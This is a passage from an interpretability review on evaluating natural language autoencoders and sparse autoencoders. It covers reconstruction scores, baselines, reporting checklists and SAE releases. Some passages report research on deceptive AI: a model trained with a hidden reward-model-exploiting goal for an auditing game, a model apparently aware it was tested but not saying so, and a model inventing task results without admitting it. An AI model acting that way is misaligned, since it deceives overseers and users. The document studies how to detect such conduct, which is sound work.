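In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a baseline reconstructor on Qwen3-8B that received the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of a description. It explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for a natural language autoencoder (NLA) that read the activations at 12 consecutive positions. Copying a few words that the researcher already has can therefore achieve most of an NLA's score.

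These results don't rule out the second explanation. A direct test would be to give the false descriptions to the reconstructor from the normal NLA. The score should stay fairly high if the final token accounts for most of it, and drop sharply if the false-start pair has learned its own pattern of falsehoods.

### Evidence that the descriptions are informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLAs in five settings where they could predict what the activation should contain. Scores on all five improved during training for all three Claude models, though some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on one classification test. That NLA explained the least variance of the three throughout, but it did best on four of the five tests. The NLAs had different target models, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it gives no reason to rank NLAs by reconstruction.

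Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French are ways to test for a hidden code. Each change reduced the variance explained only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow during training. This is good evidence that the reconstructor isn't relying on odd word choices. It isn't evidence that the claims are true, because a description that wrongly says "dog" for an activation about cats is still wrong after it is translated.

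They also deleted one claim at a time. Removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the text did more harm than removing unrelated ones. Both patterns were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak guide to whether any single claim is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) audits 1,517 claims from a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA and focuses on false claims whose wording affects the reconstruction. A deletion test alone would wrongly count these as evidence for the description.

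Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether editing a description could change the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", and the NLA's description mentioned rabbits before the model reached the rhyme. They edited the description to mention a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model switched to a rhyme about a mouse or a house. This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model. It is weaker evidence that the original description was accurate, since adding a "mouse" direction might make the model write about mice whatever it had planned.

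The auditing test is more persuasive because it measures whether the descriptions help an auditor discover something unknown. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal of exploiting biases in reward models, the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. An automated auditor had to find the common cause of the target's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the target's training data, while auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

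The auditors still failed in most of these runs. An NLA raised their success rate when they could search all of the target's training data. It gave no benefit when they could search only the pretraining data, where they quickly found the documents describing the biases. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the target, so it had already learned about these biases, and its descriptions could have come partly from its own weights rather than from the activation. That may not matter to an auditor, but it matters to someone who wants to know what a particular activation contains.

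### Identifying an activation is easier than describing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to pick out the activation. A description can pass this test and still be wrong about what the activation represents, for example when the model that writes the description and the model that reconstructs the activation from it share the same mistake.

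Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found this pattern in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. The NLA worked on a middle layer of Qwen3-8B and started from question answering and predicting nearby tokens instead of Claude's descriptions. Its reconstructions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original activations. Even with the best possible length, a reconstruction with that similarity misses about 36% (1 − 0.8²) of the activation's squared length.

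When Chalnev used each reconstruction to find its original among 1,000 activations, the closest match was correct 95.7% of the time. But the descriptions often had the right structure with the wrong details. For a story where Alice gives away apples, one description had Sarah giving away marbles.

Simple linear classifiers on the raw activations scored higher than a language model given the descriptions on all six tasks Chalnev tried. In predicting the gender of a person in a short biography, using the last token's activation, the classifier scored 81% and the language model scored 61%. On sums with two-digit answers, the descriptions never contained the right answer, although a linear classifier could read its first digit from the activation every time. The absence of something from a description is therefore poor evidence that the activation doesn't contain it.

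In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested identification and accuracy separately on a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. Each test compared two descriptions by how close the reconstructor placed them to the real activation. The original description was closer in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. Denamganaï then had another model change one claim in the original, such as "trademark" to "copyright", and kept the cases where a judge agreed that the meaning had changed. In those cases, the original was closer only 60.2% of the time (95% interval 47% to 73%), where guessing would give 50%.

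The angles explain why. The reconstruction already missed the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word moved it by another 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. By Pythagoras, which is accurate enough at these angles, the new error is

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06$$

The false claim added only 0.06 degrees of reconstruction error, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim added 1.78. Selecting descriptions by this error could therefore favour a false claim in familiar words over a true one in different words.

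The 60.2% may understate the reconstructor's ability, because Denamganaï assumes the original description was true. If the claim about trademarks was already false, changing it to copyright replaces one false claim with another, so we should expect a result near 50%. For example, if only 30% of the original claims were true, the reconstructor could prefer the true version 84% of the time and still score 0.3 × 84% + 0.7 × 50%, or 60%. The one-claim test also used only 35 conversations. The experiment would be stronger if it used only claims a grader had first confirmed against the text.

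### When more training stops helping

Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 NLA training runs on Qwen3-8B, with three seeds for each of four designs. Every test score improved over the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for inferring when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem. They suggest that training replaces details that have little effect on reconstruction with details that affect it more. Other scores, such as how often the NLA revealed a secret word that the model had learned to hide, kept rising for most of training. The checkpoint with the best reconstruction will therefore be better for some uses and worse for others.

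Their results are also evidence that an NLA does more than repeat the text. When Qwen3-8B guessed a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language, it did better with NLA descriptions than with the text itself under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. The descriptions evidently gave it information that it couldn't report when asked. But Chalnev points out that a verbalizer can do its own reasoning, so it may have made some of the inferences while writing the descriptions.

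Training can reward accuracy directly, but the timing matters. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded claims that a judge could verify, only for the final 50 steps, accuracy improved substantially and most other scores held up. When they penalised false claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague. One described a passage about a Korean language programme as an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". Vague descriptions are less likely to be wrong, so an accuracy figure needs a measure of specificity beside it.

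In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the source text from the activation, then have a separate, frozen model answer questions about the reconstruction. The reconstruction can be compared directly with the original text. They report recovering up to 17.1 percentage points more of the general meaning than the strongest earlier method, and up to 9.3 points more of the details.

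### Checks to run

Someone who publishes a score for an NLA can add the following checks, most of which need no further training of the verbalizer:

- Grade claims against the source text, separately for themes, names and details, and repeat this at several points in training. Grading the same claims against an unrelated passage gives a floor, because vague claims will fit many texts.
- Paraphrase and translate the descriptions, and report the worst cases as well as the average. In Denamganaï's test, the median paraphrase moved the reconstruction by only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description, but one in 20 moved it by more than 25%.
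- Delete claims one at a time and report the damage separately for true and false claims. Then replace confirmed true claims with close but false alternatives, to see whether the reconstructor notices.
- Train a reconstructor on the last few tokens of the source text, and report how much the NLA improves on it.
- Train again from different starting descriptions, including deliberately false ones. This is the most expensive check, but it shows directly how much of what the NLA writes depends on the starting guesses.

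Claims about the model's own reasoning are harder to check, because the source text doesn't show whether they are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, and confirming important findings by another method. They followed this advice when NLA descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested but didn't say so. These descriptions were more common on test transcripts than in ordinary use, and rewriting the test prompts to look more realistic tended to make the descriptions rarer. Šekrst and Geld object that the same pattern would appear if the activations only registered that a prompt looked artificial.

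Tasks with a known answer can help check written explanations. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete and kept the cases where it reliably invented a result without admitting it. They then counted how often the NLA's descriptions indicated that the result was made up. On transcripts where nothing was invented, the descriptions wrongly indicated invention about 1% of the time. The rate of correct detections varied so much between training seeds that they couldn't use the test to compare NLAs, so a result from a single trained NLA would mean little on this test.

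## Write an honest report

Running every check described so far would take far more compute than training most SAEs, and many papers don't need all of them. How much a report has to include depends on its claim. Researchers who say that an SAE reconstructs a layer well have to give readers enough detail to judge the score. If they also say that the SAE has found the model's features, they have to rule out the other ways of getting the same scores.

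### The minimum for any paper

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| The exact formula for variance explained, including centring, any per-token scaling and the tokens left out | Per-token scaling alone moved the score of one invented SAE from 99.95% to 20% |
| L0, activation width, dictionary size, latents in use, and latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens | An L0 of 32 is sparse for 2,304 numbers but not for 64, and the average hides latents that are always on |
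| Variance explained with and without PC1, and PC1's share | One direction can supply nearly the whole score |
| Next-token loss in nats for the original model, with the reconstruction, and with the mean activation, plus the KL divergence | Readers can work out any ratio from the losses, but not the losses from a ratio |
| PCA and an SAE with a frozen random decoder, both at the same L0 | They show how much of the score comes without learning a dictionary |
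| At least three training runs and their spread | A single run can be lucky, or can hide a method that sometimes fails |
| One test of whether the latents are readable or useful, with the score that guessing would get | Reconstruction measures neither |

L0 needs a stated unit and token count. *bsf_070926*, a short model card for a decomposition of Qwen3-8B, reports 86.5% of variance explained with 16 active blocks per token. Each block has 64 dimensions, so a token can use up to 1,024 coefficients, a quarter as many as the activation's 4,096 numbers. The card also reports that only 362 of the 4,096 blocks are in use, and that about eight of them are always on and carry about half the energy. Those few lines are enough to show that the code is much denser than "16" suggests.

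Delisle and Tan published a correction after finding that their code had counted firings over 106,496 activations but divided by 100,000, which made L0 6.5% too high.

A paper that reports the spread between runs should say what varied (the starting weights, the order of the data or the test text) and whether the figure is a standard deviation or a standard error. NeurIPS asks for both in its checklist, which Korznikov and colleagues reprint with their answers. The paper should also report failed runs. When Delisle and Tan trained three gated SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B, one diverged and ended with a content FVU of about 240%. Someone who trained only one of the three would have had a two-in-three chance of missing this.

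### What a claim about features requires

A paper that says its latents are the model's features needs everything in the table, and more:

- All three frozen baselines, on every score that the paper uses as evidence.
- How often the latents it names reappear in runs from different starting weights, next to the rate expected by chance.
- An intervention that uses each latent's direction, because probing and written descriptions gave the same scores after Chanin shuffled the directions.
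- Results at several values of L0, because too low a value pushes latents to mix features.
- The same method trained on planted features, where a wrong dictionary can't pass unnoticed.
- A model with random weights, if the claim is that the latents show something the model learned.

A latent can pass most of these checks and still be wrong, as the merged latent for "French legal text" probably would. The checks can therefore support a claim such as "these 40 latents recur, beat their controls and have the effects we describe", but not the same claim about a whole dictionary, because half its latents may not reappear in the next run.

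### Two existing proposals

The protocol from Korznikov and colleagues compares a new SAE with all three frozen baselines on every score used as evidence. It repeats runs where feasible and gives no overall pass or fail. The frozen-decoder baseline uses covariance-based random directions, and the other two use uniform ones.

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues recommend training SAEs at several L0 values between 20 and 200, alongside directly comparable baselines. Many scores rise or fall with L0, so a method tested at one value may look better only because its code is denser.

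The two proposals complement each other. The first tests whether a score reflects learning at all, but leaves open which scores to use and at what L0. The second recommends scores and a range of L0, but has no random control. The PCA baseline in *SAEBench* doesn't fill this gap, because it keeps every component and so reconstructs perfectly with an L0 of about 2,304, far outside the recommended range.

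Neither proposal includes reporting the variance outside PC1. Karvonen and colleagues exclude start, end and padding tokens from all their evaluations, which happens to help on their main model, Gemma-2-2B. Excluding the first position and all special tokens cuts PC1's share of the variance in that model from 77% to 15%, according to Delisle and Tan. The same exclusion barely changes PC1's share in Qwen-2.5-7B.

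PC1 also makes the protocol's frozen decoder too weak a control. About half of the random directions drawn from the covariance of Qwen's activations would lie within three degrees of PC1, because PC1 carries 99.9% of the variance. A frozen decoder made of such directions could represent little besides PC1, so a trained SAE would beat it easily. On Llama-3-8B, where PC1 may be similarly dominant, one frozen decoder drawn this way explained 0% of the variance, although that run may have failed for another reason. Removing PC1 before estimating the covariance, and comparing the SAEs on content variance, would make the control fairer.

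### What recent releases document

Most people meet SAEs as downloads, so the documentation of the large releases matters more than that of any single paper.

*Qwen-Scope* describes its SAEs clearly. A table lists the model, layers, activation width, dictionary size and L0 for each of the 14 groups of SAEs, and identifies one of the seven models as a chat model and the rest as base models. The Qwen team also describes the loss term it used to keep latents from dying, and says that almost all the SAEs have a negligible number of dead latents. But the section on training gives no reconstruction score, splice cost, number of seeds or number of training tokens. The training text is private. The cutoff for removing very long activations is also missing, so a user can't tell exactly which tokens the SAEs should handle.

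Gemma Scope 2 is broader: Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters, plus transcoders and other decompositions that span several layers. Google DeepMind's release page, *Gemma Scope*, says that Matryoshka training helps the SAEs "detect more useful concepts". A reconstruction score can't support that claim, because it doesn't measure usefulness. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, train the transcoders on squared error too, so a transcoder's score needs the same supporting figures as an SAE's.

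The labels on downloadable SAEs leave out useful information. Gemma Scope 2 labels L0 as "small" or "medium". Delisle and Tan measured these as 20 to 24 and 57 to 62 active latents, respectively, on Gemma-3-1B. They identify the Llama Scope SAEs by layer and width alone, and measured their L0 at 29 to 35. Software catalogues can omit L0 altogether. Decode Research's *qwen3-30b-a3b-base*, a catalogue page for loading the Qwen SAEs, lists only each SAE's name, place in the model and width.

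Delisle and Tan also supplied the most important missing figures by scoring the releases themselves. The table shows one middle-layer SAE from each.

| Release and model | L0 | Variance explained | Content variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma-3-1B | 61 | 88% | 73% |
| Llama Scope, Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 63% | 62% |
| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3-8B, all tokens | 100 | 85% | far below zero |
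| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3-8B, without the longest 0.8% | 100 | 72% | 72% |

Gemma Scope 2 leads Llama Scope by 25 percentage points in the third column but by 11 points on content variance, and the Gemma SAE uses almost twice as many latents per token. These measurements come from short Wikipedia passages, so the developers may get different results on their own data.

Good documentation doesn't require a large team. *qwen3 0.6b SAE*, a hobbyist's model card, lists variance explained, L0 and dead latents for each finished layer, and names the text and the seed. Variance explained jumps from 74% at layer 1 to 99.6% at layer 2, with L0 at about 50 in both. The likely cause is massive activations, which tend to appear within a single layer. The card calls variance explained "a blunt ruler" and advises readers to check how the variance is distributed before comparing model families. It also says that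 outliers lower the score, but here they probably raised it.

### A worked report

Suppose a paper claims that "our SAE explains 99.96% of the variance in the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B." The figure is correct for the standard SAE that Delisle and Tan trained, and they published it to show how misleading it is. Their paper contains enough information to fill in most of the checklist.

| Item | Value |
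|---|---|
| Place in the model | Residual stream after layer 14 of 28, counting from zero |
| Training data | 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, in passages of at most 128 tokens |
| Formula | One minus squared error divided by squared distance from the training mean |
| Scaling | Mean subtracted, no per-token scaling |
| Tokens left out | Padding only |
| L0 and activation width | 64 and 3,584 |
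| Dictionary | 14,336 latents, of which 5,098 fire on more than about one token in 1,000 |
| Latents firing on more than 10% of tokens | Not reported |
| Variance explained | 99.96% |
| PC1's share of the variance | 99.89% |
| Content variance explained | 67.0% |
| Same, by PCA with 64 coefficients | 41% with fixed components, 53% with components chosen for each token |
| Original loss | 2.51 nats |
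| Loss with the reconstruction | 2.63 nats |
| Loss with zeros or the mean activation | Not reported |
| KL divergence | Not reported |
| Frozen baselines | Not reported |
| Runs | Three for reconstruction, one for the losses |
| Spread in content variance explained | Standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, on a smaller test set |
| Latents that recur in another run | 48% of those in use, 6% of the 50 most important |
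| Descriptions, 100 random latents | AUC of 0.76 to 0.79 |
| Descriptions, 100 most important latents | AUC of 0.52 to 0.59 |
| Probing with 20 latents | 79% accuracy, against 86% for the whole activation and 47% for 20 random latents |
| Switching "is" and "are" with five important latents | 0% success |

The rows on descriptions show why a report has to include how its latents were chosen. Delisle and Tan used two language models, one to write the descriptions and one to test them, then swapped their roles. The descriptions worked fairly well for randomly chosen latents, but were only slightly better than guessing for the latents whose removal hurt the model most. Someone who tested only a random sample would call this SAE readable and miss how poorly the descriptions work for its most important latents.

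The test also depended on which inactive passages were used as negatives. When those passages activated a latent with a similar direction, the score for random latents fell to 0.67.

The frozen baselines are the most important missing entries. The geometric calculation that explained frozen decoders in Gemma gives a rough estimate of their score. It predicts that 64 of 14,336 uniformly random directions in 3,584 dimensions would explain about 13% of the content variance, if the SAE uses all 64 latents for content. The trained SAE's 67% is far above that and above the better PCA score, so learning the dictionary probably helped a lot. But the calculation ignores what a trained encoder would add, so it can't replace the experiment.

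The evidence supports a claim like this one:

> With 64 active latents per token, the SAE explains 67% of the variance outside the first principal component, which holds 99.9% of the total. PCA with 64 coefficients chosen for each token explains 53%. Replacing the activations with the reconstructions raises the next-token loss from 2.51 to 2.63 nats on short Wikipedia passages. About half of the latents in use recur in a second training run, but only 3 of the 50 that most affect the loss do. Without frozen baselines, these results don't establish that the latents are features of the model.

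It is much longer than the original, but it fits in an abstract. A shorter version could stop after the third sentence if the paper made no claims about individual latents.

### What the extra checks cost

Several of the most informative items take little compute. Splitting the variance requires the principal components of a sample of activations, and Delisle and Tan used 50,000. Their recorded runs of the PCA baselines and splice tests took between 2 and 28 minutes per model. The whole of *SAEBench* takes longer. Karvonen and colleagues list 110 minutes per SAE on one consumer graphics card, after 152 minutes of setup. (Their text gives 65 and 107 minutes, apparently without the 45 minutes that RAVEL adds to each.)

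Training takes the most time. Each SAE took 12 hours in the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues. At that rate, the minimum suggested here, three runs plus one with a frozen decoder, would take 48 hours. Three frozen baselines with three seeds each would raise the total to 144 hours, and repeating that at five values of L0 would take 720. Korznikov and colleagues themselves used only one seed for most L0 values and three at an L0 of 160, and they scored interpretability in a single run.

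Shorter training runs can save compute. Karvonen and colleagues found that many of their scores reached most of their final value after 50 million of 500 million tokens. A comparison with frozen baselines could therefore use runs a tenth as long, provided the new SAE gets the same short run. Short runs wouldn't work for testing whether latents recur, because dictionaries keep changing long after the other scores have settled.

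For the large releases, cost is a serious objection. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) gave the high cost of training a comprehensive suite as the reason that research outside industry was limited. The table in *Qwen-Scope* adds up to 544 SAEs, and training the method and three baselines with three seeds each would raise that to 6,528. That many runs are unnecessary, because running the full set of controls on one layer of each of the seven models, at one L0, would add only 77 runs, or about 14%, to the release. Users would then know whether the method beats its controls on each model, though not on every layer.

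### Whether one number is enough

Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining scores into one. The practical objection is that people choosing between dozens of dictionaries will sort them by something, and if a paper doesn't offer a good number, they will use whichever one the software prints. Reconstruction error also separates similar SAEs more reliably than almost any other score, as Chanin's audit found.

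If a paper has to lead with one number, content variance explained at a stated L0 is a better choice than total variance explained, and PCA's score at the same L0 should appear beside it. Content variance is still a poor basis for choosing an SAE. Whitening slightly improved it on GPT-2 while increasing the damage to the model's predictions, so the paper has to report the loss in nats nearby.

### Whether usefulness should replace these scores

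A more radical proposal is to stop grading reconstructions and ask whether SAEs help with real tasks. *Qwen-Scope* makes its case almost entirely this way, using latents to detect toxic text, to fix unwanted language switching and endless repetition, and to estimate how redundant a benchmark is. A clear advantage is that we don't have to settle what a feature is to show that a tool works. But good results on a task are weak evidence for SAEs if they are compared only with weak alternatives.

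The test on language switching compares the SAE method with two methods that don't use an SAE. During fine-tuning, the team penalised SAE latents linked to a language whenever the text was in another language. In Qwen3-1.7B, with the larger of two training sets, this reduced unwanted switches to Chinese by 72%, compared with 35% for the better of the two alternatives. In Qwen3-8B the figures were 31% and 27%. This is good evidence that the method helps, at least in the smaller model, but weaker evidence that the SAE was necessary, because neither alternative penalised a direction found by comparing average activations on Chinese and other text.

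The repetition test is less conclusive. The team increased a latent's activation to make the model repeat itself, then used the repetitive outputs as bad examples in reinforcement learning. Repetition fell much faster than with ordinary training, but this shows only that adding repetitive examples helps, and there may be simpler ways to produce them.

The benchmark test needs a different control, for benchmark size. Across 17 benchmarks, a measure based on how quickly new questions stop activating new latents had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with how few questions are needed to rank models. Both tend to rise with the number of questions in the benchmark, so size alone might account for much of the correlation. The team points to exceptions, such as a benchmark of 26,529 questions with fairly low redundancy. A frozen random SAE would also be a useful control, because a random code did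 as well as a trained one in one of Benson and colleagues' satellite tests.

Success on a task also depends on only a handful of latents. A few good latents in an SAE with 32,768 could be enough to fix language switching, even if the rest were arbitrary. Someone who wants to fix language switching can ignore the rest and should use the task result instead of the reconstruction score. But tracing how the model reaches an answer depends on latents that nobody chose in advance, so a researcher doing that needs to know how much of the activation the latents leave out.
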